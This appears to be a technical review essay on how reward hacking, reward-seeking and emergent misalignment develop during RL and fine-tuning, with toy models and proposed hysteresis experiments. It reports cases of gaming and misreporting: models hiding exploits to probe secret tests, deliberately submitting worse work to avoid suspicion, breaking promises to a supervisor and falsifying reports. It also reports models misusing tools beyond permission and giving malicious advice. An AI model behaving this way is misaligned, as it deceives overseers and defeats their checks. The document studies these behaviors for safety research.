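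The main quantity they scaled was the size of the agent's network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As a check, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine pairs the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular network size:

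| Simulation | What the designer wants | Flaw in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | short commutes, little acceleration | too small a penalty for changing lanes |
| Traffic | short commutes, little acceleration | average speed replaces commute time |
| Traffic | short commutes, little acceleration | speed counts only near the merge |
| Epidemic | a balance of health, economic and political costs | political cost is left out |

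The clearest example used average speed as the reward. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed and the average rose.

The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, because an agent may behave well at every size tested and then change at the next. They also tried to detect the change by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller one. One detector rated bad agents as more anomalous than good ones 88% of the time in the epidemic task, but only 57% of the time in one of the traffic tasks, compared with 50% for random guessing.

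The warning is sound, but these drops are weak evidence for a bifurcation because they come from comparing separately trained networks of different sizes. The only test that followed training over time was on Riverraid, which is not among the four sudden cases. There, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and later declined.

Reward hacking has since become common in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent cases. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. A Claude Mythos model from Anthropic obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show that models hack rewards,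 but not how the behavior grew during training. Deployed agents can also pick up cheating from one another while their weights stay fixed, which needs a different explanation.

### A model with two behaviors

A very small model shows how suddenly a hack can take over. Suppose that an agent can respond to a task in two ways, by solving it or by using a hack, and that the hack earns $D$ more reward on average. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that use the hack. The agent has one weight for each behavior, $a$ for the hack and $b$ for the solution, and

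$$p = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

The average reward is a constant plus $Dp$. The simplest form of RL, plain policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction that raises this average fastest:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = D\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -D\,p(1-p)$$

This is the optimization pressure. It nearly vanishes when $p$ is close to zero, because an agent that hardly ever tries the hack is hardly ever rewarded for it. A given change in the weights also moves $p$ less when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, which contributes the same factor again:

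$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the hack starts at one attempt in a thousand, it spreads as follows:

| Time, in units of $1/D$ | Share of attempts that use the hack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 251 | 0.2% |
| 452 | 1% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 506 | 50% |
| 513 | 90% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

The hack takes 500 units to reach 10% and only 13 more to reach 90%. $D$ stays constant throughout and the unhacked state is unstable from the start, so the agent crosses no threshold during the fast rise, even though it looks like a jump on a graph.

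The model has a bifurcation at $D = 0$, where the stable state switches from $p = 0$ for negative $D$ to $p = 1$ for positive $D$. $D$ is also a usable control parameter. Suppose the agent solves 60% of its tasks, the hack always passes the automatic test, and an inspector catches the hack with probability $c$ and then gives no reward. The hack earns $1 - c$ on average, so $D = 0.4 - c$ and the threshold is $c = 0.4$. At $c = 0.35$ the hack is favored, but it still takes 10,000 units of time to grow from 0.1% to 10%. A developer who lowered $c$ to 0.35 might see nothing wrong for most of the run.

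Reversing the cause is just as slow. If $D$ changes sign when the hack has reached 99.9%, the running total of $D$ over time must fall by 500 before the share drops to 90%. With $D = -0.1$, that takes 5,000 units of time, and after 4,000 of them the agent would still be hacking in 99.5% of attempts. The system has no second stable state, so this delay is not hysteresis, though an observer could easily mistake it for that. The share depends only on the running total of $D$, so an equal amount of reversed training returns the agent exactly to where it began. Holding $D$ slightly below zero and waiting would distinguish the two, because with hysteresis the agent would keep hacking indefinitely.

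If training stops, the model keeps the hack, because nothing changes its weights any more. The Millennium Bridge's sway, by contrast, died down once people stopped walking.

The long wait allows a forecast. While $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls at the constant rate $2D$, so a plot of $1/p$ against time is a straight line that can be extended to predict when takeoff will occur. But the change in $p$ is hard to measure. Halfway through the wait, the share has only risen from one attempt in 1,000 to one in 500, and telling these apart takes several thousand attempts and a reliable way to recognize the hack.

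### What practical methods change

Most current RL for language models modifies the plain policy gradient. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to the same question and scores each one by its deviation from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight uses the hack and the other seven all earn the same reward, the hack's score is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$, whether it earned slightly more than the others or far more.

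For a rare hack, this amounts to replacing $D$ with 2.6. The wait from 0.1% falls to about 190 units of time, compared with 5,000 for plain policy gradient with $D = 0.1$. The sign of $D$ still determines which behavior wins, but a hack with a tiny advantage spreads as fast as one with a large advantage. Real rewards also vary for other reasons, which raises the standard deviation and weakens this effect.

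Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is a constant $k$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the initial share is $p_0$, the long-run share $p^*$ then satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{D/k}$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$, the hack settles at 10% when $D = 4.7k$ and at 90% when $D = 9.1k$. Each $D$ has exactly one long-run state, which changes smoothly with $D$, so the penalty removes the bifurcation. The rise is steep but continuous, and $p_0$ and $k$ determine where it occurs.

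The model may also explain the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found. As networks grow, the proxy rewards from merging and from blocking the ramp may both change smoothly. If the two curves cross at some network size, $D$ changes sign there and the favored behavior switches. One could test this by forcing agents of each size to use each strategy and comparing the proxy rewards. If $D$ shrank steadily toward zero as size increased, the switch would have been predictable.

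### When a shortcut competes with a skill

In the two-behavior model, $D$ is fixed. In practice, an agent also gets better at solving tasks, which makes hacking less attractive. This seems to matter in an experiment from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026). The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the setting, with three runs of 100 updates per setting.

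Afterwards, the researchers gave every model wrong hints. One of the three models trained on 50% accurate hints followed almost all of the wrong hints, as did two of three at both 75% and 90%. The wrong hints had almost no influence on models trained at 10% and 25% accuracy. Models trained without hints learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of plain questions correctly.

Hint accuracy, $q$, is a smooth control parameter, and the two-behavior model roughly describes its effect. A model that always follows the hint earns $q$, while one that calculates earns its own accuracy, $s$, so following the hint has an advantage of $D = q - s$. Early in training $s$ may be below $q$, in which case copying spreads. If the model learns arithmetic quickly enough, $s$ overtakes $q$ and copying dies out again. Small differences between runs can determine whether this happens.

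There may well be a second stable state here. A model that always copies the hint gets the same reward whether or not it could have done the sum, so its arithmetic stops improving and copying remains the better choice. Even at $q = 0.9$, copying earns less than the 99% that arithmetic would bring. To test for hysteresis, one could take one of these models, lower the accuracy of its hints step by step and record when it stops following them. Soubki and colleagues kept the accuracy fixed during each run, and 100 updates may be too few to show where the runs settle.

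### Accounting for traits that spread

Their main purpose was to explain how RL can change traits that it doesn't reward. They compare this to the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. Let $s$ now be a score for how strongly an output shows some trait, $T$ the average of $s$ over the model's outputs, and $\omega$ the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability. If an output's score doesn't change, the trait changes by

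$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation of evolutionary biology without its second term, which covers changes in the scores. For example, if 10% of outputs show a trait and an update makes each of those 1.2 times as likely, the covariance is 0.02 and the share rises to 12%. The trait spreads if it happens to be common among outputs that training reinforces, even if it contributes nothing to the reward.

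In the arithmetic experiment, the equation matched the total change in hint-following to within 0.016 in every condition. Soubki and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics and tracked 15 internal features, using a tool that decomposes a model's activity into many separate patterns. The equation's estimates of how these features changed had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active. Most of the change came in the first three to five of the 20 updates, but accuracy kept improving after that.

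This agreement doesn't show that the equation can forecast a takeover, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model after an update as well as the model before it. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the equation as an accounting mechanism. A forecast would also need a rule for how $\omega$ changes as training continues. The two-behavior model has such a rule only because it leaves out nearly everything except those two behaviors.

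### Forecasts for reward-seeking

Another attempt from 2026 makes a prediction about reward-seeking, a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeker works honestly when it believes the grader rewards honest work, but it may not do so in settings where it believes otherwise.

*Physics of RL* describes a simulation in which a model trains in many environments at once. In each environment, the model either reasons about the grader (reward-seeking) or uses a local skill that ignores it. Both approaches improve with practice, and what the model learns in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it performs better at the start or because it improves faster. Additional environments help reward-seeking further if it transfers at least as well as the local skills.

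The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. This relationship is a scaling law, with a boundary close to a straight line on log-log axes. The two-behavior model provides a possible explanation. If training in $n$ environments makes the habit grow $n$ times as fast, it takes off after a time of about $1/(2Dnp_0)$. A habit that starts ten times rarer then needs ten times as many environments to take off in the same time.

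No one has tested this law on a language model, and the simulation makes strong assumptions. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help the model when it does think about the grader. A commenter also objected that the simulation leaves out the drawbacks of reward-seeking. The commenter argued that if reward-seeking depends on local skill in each environment, improving that skill directly may work better.

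Both approaches can reach perfect performance in the simulation, so a model can end up with either one. The boundary separates starting points that lead to one approach from those that lead to the other, and it also need not be a bifurcation. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also focuses on the starting point and on what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". The factor $p^2$ produces these dynamics, since a behavior that is twice as common at the start grows four times as fast.

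Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on 3 December 2026, introduces a more formal framework called trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the root cause. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes a step beyond a simulation by reporting that the decomposition holds across RL pipelines and models. But attributing a change to its causes is still easier than forecasting when a trait will take over, because the pressures change as the model learns.

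### One main direction, moving steadily

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL changes each weight matrix mainly along a single direction. The change along that direction accounts for almost all of the improvement in reasoning and grows nearly linearly during training, so researchers can predict later checkpoints from early ones.

This is evidence that a few modes dominate, although a large model has hundreds of weight matrices, each with its own direction. It is not evidence for a jump. If $a - b$ in the two-behavior model rose at a constant speed, the hack would follow an ordinary S-shaped curve, and going from 10% to 90% would take about a third of the time needed to go from 0.1% to 99.9%. Under plain policy gradient, however, $a - b$ moves 250 times faster at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.001$.

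Steady movement is therefore evidence against a sudden takeoff of the main skill that training rewards. It is weaker evidence against a sudden takeoff of a rare hack, which contributes very little to the total change in the weights until it becomes common. Xu's grokking experiments are a reason for caution, because small movements outside the leading directions were essential there.

### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

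The best evidence on how reward-seeking develops comes from a production training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, examined four checkpoints from that run. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training.

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the measure is

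$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model favors the grader. The researchers used three such matters of style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations.

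Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, $\Delta$ rose from the early to the late checkpoints of o3 in all three pairings with the grader, but changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. Later checkpoints are unlikely to have simply been better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every pairing.

The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Measured by $\Delta$, the effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, in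 which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Training a model to reward-hack also makes it more sensitive to the grader. Switching the model's belief about the grader changed its coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

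### Was the growth gradual?

The answer is probably yes, as far as four checkpoints can show. The rise was nearly monotonic on two of the four main coding evaluations. On the other two, the change was smaller, and for some pairings it was uncertain or slightly negative. The honesty tests compared only an early and a late checkpoint, so they don't show what happened in between.

Four checkpoints cannot rule out a sudden change. Under the two-behavior model, a hack's rise from 10% to 90% would take up less than 3% of the time it needed to reach 90%, so all four checkpoints would probably miss the rise. Averaging also hides jumps. If reward-seeking took off suddenly in each of 14 evaluations but at different times, the average would climb smoothly. Also, $\Delta$ measures how strongly a belief about the grader affects behavior, not the share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader.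 Two checkpoints from the o3 run hardly differed by the second measure, since they openly reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts on evaluations designed to elicit such reasoning.

Nobody located a threshold in the run or predicted one beforehand. Amount of training is time, as in the other training runs, and the researchers did not vary the reward to see whether the tendency would shrink. Finding out would take many more checkpoints, separate curves for each evaluation, and a branch of the run in which the grader starts to penalize the behavior. (Experiments on fine-tuned models have tested reversal more directly.)

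The effect also isn't universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that it did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checkable rewards.

Olmo 3 may simply not have become a reward-seeker. The invented documents may also have influenced its behavior less, a problem that Højmark and colleagues met in some of their own evaluations. Or training may have stopped too early. In the two-behavior model, the wait is inversely proportional to the starting share, so an AI model that starts out reward-seeking in one attempt in 10,000 needs ten times as much training as one that starts at one in 1,000. Two similar runs could therefore give opposite results.

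## Harmful fine-tuning and preference training: can the change be reversed?

Reversal is easier to test with fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than a production run like o3's. Several groups have used fine-tuning to make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well again. Most of their experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area starts to behave badly in general.

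### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Good advice on the same subjects did not have this effect.

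Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligns much smaller models, and the form of the data seems to be part of the reason. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and the code version caused about half as much misalignment on average.

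### Is the onset sudden?

The share of bad examples in the training data is a natural control parameter. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code.

These values depend heavily on the test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they told the model to write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for the one trained on 90%. Misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code on some questions, but peaked at an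 intermediate share and then declined on others, so no single share marks a qualitative change in the model's behavior.

In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs, the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed aligned until step 8 of 40, when it had already learned 93% of the coding task, and then its alignment deteriorated sharply. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose smoothly as the training loss fell, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. The two results may be compatible. On a logarithmic scale, a fall in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as much as one from 2 to 1, so misalignment can keep growing after the task looks nearly learned.

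Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that Turner and colleagues went further in 2025, tracing the effect to a single "rank-1" direction in the model's weights, with an abrupt switch from good to bad behavior. The term "rank-1" comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A rank-1 adapter can change a weight matrix only by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row.

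Rao and colleagues looked for the transition in their own replication. If $v_t$ is the column or row at step $t$, they calculated the cosine of the angle between

$$v_{t-5} - v_t \quad\text{and}\quad v_{t+5} - v_t$$

The cosine is $-1$ if the adapter is moving in a straight line and $+1$ if it has just turned back. It peaked suddenly around step 200 of the first round of bad training, but the model's behavior did not change at that point. In later rounds the cosine rose and fell many times, whether the model was getting better or worse. So a turn in the path of the weights is not a reliable order parameter for misalignment.

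### One direction or several?

A rank-1 adapter has only one direction by design, so its success doesn't show that a single mode dominates when a model is free to change in other ways. Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o's internal features is better evidence. They decomposed the model's activity into 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened or weakened these features and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

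They call the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. Its activity perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across the training subjects they compared.

This feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the standard test still found no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code already misbehave when a question resembles the training data. The feature may therefore have detected misbehavior that the test missed, rather than given early warning of misbehavior still to come.

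Only ten of the 2.1 million features are involved, but they have different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature did increase factual errors. No misaligned model's overall pattern of bad behavior matched the effect of any single feature.

The dominant direction also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a persona direction in the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Removing it from one misaligned version cut the rate of bad answers from 21% to 10%. When they trained the model on insecure code with LoRA, the training used this direction, and 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. Adjusting all the weights on the same data did not use it, and 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

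They also steered a model away from the direction while training all its weights on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in a smaller model. If this direction were the only mode losing stability, blocking it should have prevented the change, so training must have been able to produce the same behavior in other ways.

Li and colleagues dispute that a shared direction exists. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models and compared them. In the open model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated ($-0.04$). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

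In August 2026, Li and colleagues proposed instead that misalignment spreads according to similarity between data. They ran the training questions and 822 test questions through the original model and recorded its internal activity. The closer a test question was to the average training question, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and "evilness" averaged $-0.73$ over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with $-0.07$ before fine-tuning. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil persona.

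The correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses scores averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and comes from the best layer of each model. Still, the distance was measured before the harmful training, so it does predict which questions will bring out bad answers. It does not predict the training step or the share of bad data at which those answers will begin.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, add that where bad behavior spreads depends more on the task than on the subject. For example, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to summarize a medical text badly.

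### Training a model back and forth

In July 2026 Rao and colleagues published the most direct attempt to reverse the change repeatedly. They wrote a safe answer to match each of 6,000 risky financial answers, then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three rounds of about 700 steps each. The rounds alternated between risky and safe answers, and some runs started with the risky ones while others started with the safe ones. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

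At first, the model seemed to recover almost immediately. About 40 safe examples cut misalignment sharply, and the model stayed aligned through the next round of harmful training. This looked like a lasting drop in its susceptibility to such training.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length. In their detailed results, the model still realigned soon after the switch to safe data, although they write in the abstract that the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The clearer change was that another round of bad training could now misalign the model again, so its apparent immunity had come from the length of the answers.

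They don't explain why length had this effect. A longer answer contains more tokens to learn from, so the safe round may have trained the model more than the risky one did. They tested one model on this task and report no repeated runs with different seeds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Other studies also find that recovery is easy. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that gave misaligned answers about 18% of the time and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the rate was 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models on good answers from each of 12 combinations of subject and task. Most combinations cut misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it.

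None of this rules out hysteresis, because all these experiments switch the data from entirely bad to entirely good. In the textbook equation for hard onset, the oscillation starts at $\mu = 0$ as $\mu$ rises and stops at $\mu = -1/4$ as $\mu$ falls. Someone who only compared $\mu = 1$ with $\mu = -1$ would see it start and stop every time but miss the gap between those two values. If a fine-tuned model has a range in which both good and bad behavior are stable, that range lies at some intermediate mixture of good and bad data.

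### Fast recovery with a long tail

Recovery here is much faster than in the two-behavior model of reward hacking, where an agent that almost always hacks is slow to change because it rarely tries anything else. Fine-tuning supplies the good answer directly. Let $p$ be the share of bad answers in the same kind of model, now trained only on good ones. Gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2p^2(1-p)$$

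Starting from 99.9% bad answers, the share falls as follows, with time again measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate:

| Share of bad answers | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 55 |
| 0.1% | 506 |

The first 90 percentage points disappear quickly and the last one takes most of the time, because the push toward good answers weakens as the error shrinks. The only stable state is $p = 0$. A quick recovery that leaves a small remainder is therefore normal and doesn't require a second stable state.

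Some misaligned behavior does remain in real models after retraining. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then looked almost entirely aligned on standard questions, but when told to answer in a Python string, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Ordinary conversations rarely contain such instructions, so the second round of training may have done little to change the model's behavior in that setting. Wang and colleagues also found that some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

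### The same behavior in a different state

A model can also return to its original rate of misbehavior without returning to its original state. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Huang, Chen and Dong trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on bad advice for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on good advice until its misalignment rate was within three percentage points of where it had started. At that point they measured the probability the model assigned to the original bad answers.

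In all three seeds, the bad answers remained more probable than before any of this training. After 1,024 steps of bad training and a full behavioral recovery, the average gain was about 20% per token. This comparison is imperfect because the original model had not gone through the round of good advice, which could also make text of this kind more probable. A better test is whether longer bad training leaves a larger trace. This trend was noisy for misalignment, but in a parallel experiment that made a model safer and then reversed the change, the trace grew with every increase in training length in all three seeds.

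Their theory explains how a model can misbehave at the same rate in two different states. Suppose a model has two good answers with probability 45% each and two bad ones, A and B, with 5% each. After bad training on A and a partial reversal, A might have 9% and B 1%. The model misbehaves 10% of the time both before the bad training and after the reversal. But if the model has one adjustable weight per answer, training it on A again initially raises the share of bad answers 41% faster than the first time, because A already has most of the bad answers' probability.

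Huang and colleagues also observed faster relearning. Models with a longer history of bad training became misaligned again more quickly, although all had started the last round with about the same rate of misalignment. This path dependence matters for safety because an ordinary behavioral test would not distinguish these models. It is not yet evidence of hysteresis, because the researchers stopped each reversal as soon as the behavior matched its starting level, and more good training might have removed the difference.

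Zhang and colleagues looked for another kind of path dependence. They trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Runs that reached a similar training loss ended with similar misalignment, and the apparent exceptions shrank as the number of test questions grew. So for runs with similar loss, the schedule made little difference, at least while the data stayed the same.

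### Preference training at different values of beta

One study claims to have found hysteresis itself. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, examined direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one to the other. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer and $\pi_0$ the probability that it gave before training. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, define

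$$h = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

This is how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\beta h})$, where $\beta$ is a number that the developer chooses. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of weight decay.)

Pollanen trained three models with seven billion weights at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1, starting from a fresh copy each time. He then tested several skills by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers, with a positive score meaning that the model favored the right one. Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly with $\beta$, and the logic score of LLaMA-2-7B stayed negative. In Mistral-7B, the logic score rose above zero in a narrow band:

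| $\beta$ | Logic score, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | $-0.33$ |
| 0.006 | $-0.23$ |
| 0.008 | $+0.16$ |
| 0.009 | $-0.06$ |
| 0.010 | $+0.04$ |
| 0.012 | $+0.15$ |
| 0.015 | $-0.04$ |
| 0.020 | $-0.02$ |
| 0.050 | $-0.44$ |

The evidence for what Pollanen calls a phase transition is weak. Each value in the table comes from one run. He repeated the training with five seeds at $\beta = 0.006$, and the score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so most of the sign changes between 0.008 and 0.020 could be chance. The broader rise and fall may be real, but it looks more gradual than sudden.

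Zero isn't a special value for this score, either, which averages only three questions. At $\beta = 0.010$ their separate scores were $-0.62$, $+2.38$ and $-1.62$, so replacing one question could have moved the whole curve above or below zero. The best sign of a sudden change is that step-to-step fluctuations during training fell by 37% between $\beta = 0.008$ and 0.009, again in single runs.

To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B along two paths with five seeds each. One path had 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$. The other had 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The average logic score was $+0.29$ after the direct path and $-0.12$ after the detour, with $p = 0.032$ in a paired t-test. (Here $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the path made no difference.)

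The detour was worse with all five seeds, so there is probably an effect. A second test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave $p = 0.0625$, the lowest value possible with five pairs, so it does little to change the strength of the evidence. Pollanen also compared two other skills, and the result for logic would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons.

A more serious problem is that the detour had twice as many training steps. Pollanen argues that the model did worse despite the extra training, but the extra training may have been the cause. A control run of 400 steps at $\beta = 0.01$ is missing. If that also scored around $-0.12$, the detour through 0.02 would have had no effect of its own.

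The interpretation of $\beta$ is doubtful too. Pollanen treats it as "alignment pressure", so that the detour exposes the model to too much pressure. In the usual reading, a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point, as the constant $k$ does in the penalty on drift in reinforcement learning. The push on $h$ has strength

$$\frac{\beta}{1 + e^{\beta h}}$$

The push falls to a tenth of its initial value when $h$ reaches 29 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 294 for $\beta = 0.01$. A larger $\beta$ makes the initial push stronger, which may be why $\beta$ resembles pressure, but the push fades sooner. The optimizer Pollanen used rescales its steps, which largely cancels the difference in initial strength.

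Pollanen's numbers seem to fit the usual reading, in which a higher $\beta$ restrains the model more. Training software commonly records $\beta h$ as the "margin" between preferred and rejected answers. If his margins follow this convention, the final value of $h$ in Mistral-7B was about 2,800 at the lowest $\beta$ and 83 at the highest, so the model moved much farther from its starting point when $\beta$ was small. Later in the paper, Pollanen suggests that the term restraining the model may dominate at high $\beta$. The detour would then tighten the restraint and later loosen it, and "over-alignment" would be the wrong name for its effect.

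### How to tell hysteresis from path dependence

Changing a system's conditions and then restoring them once can show that its state depends on its history, but showing hysteresis requires finding where the system switches in each direction. Researchers could calculate both switching points exactly for the three-layer linear network, but they have to measure them in a language model.

For emergent misalignment, researchers could start fine-tuning with no bad examples, raise their share by ten percentage points at a time to 100%, and then lower it in the same steps. At each share, they would train until the rate of misaligned answers stopped changing, and train longer near any suspected threshold, where recovery may be slow. The good and bad answers should be the same length, and the examples should be new throughout so that the model doesn't just memorize a small set.

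The speed of the sweep matters because any slow system lags behind its cause. Suppose the rate of misalignment follows the share of bad data with a delay of 50 steps. If the share rises and falls by 0.1 percentage points per step, the curve shifts by 5 points in each direction, which produces a gap of 10 points between the way up and the way down. At a tenth of the speed, the gap is 1 point. A gap caused by two stable states levels off instead of vanishing in proportion to the speed. (Random noise complicates this, since a very slow sweep gives the model time to jump between the states by chance.)

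The experiment also needs to control for the amount of training, because the model has always had more training by the time the share of bad data comes back down. Half the runs should therefore start with entirely bad data and lower its share first. Other runs should stay at one intermediate share for the length of a full sweep. In the DPO experiment, the equivalent would be to compare 400 steps at $\beta = 0.01$ with 200 steps at either 0.02 or 0.005 followed by 200 at 0.01. Every change should be measured from the same original model. Each version needs several seeds, preferably more than five.

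Repeating the sweep would then separate hysteresis from other kinds of path dependence:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The curves up and down coincide | no hysteresis in the range tested |
| The gap shrinks in proportion to the speed | slow response |
| The gap levels off, and later sweeps repeat the same loop | hysteresis |
| The curves shift with every sweep | lasting effects of earlier training |

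More than one of these can happen at once. For example, the trace that Huang and colleagues measured could make a model switch a little earlier on every upward sweep even if the model also had two stable states. None of the harmful fine-tuning studies described here slowly raised and lowered the share of bad data within one model. Rao and colleagues already have most of what this test needs, including paired good and bad answers of similar length and a model small enough to train many times.

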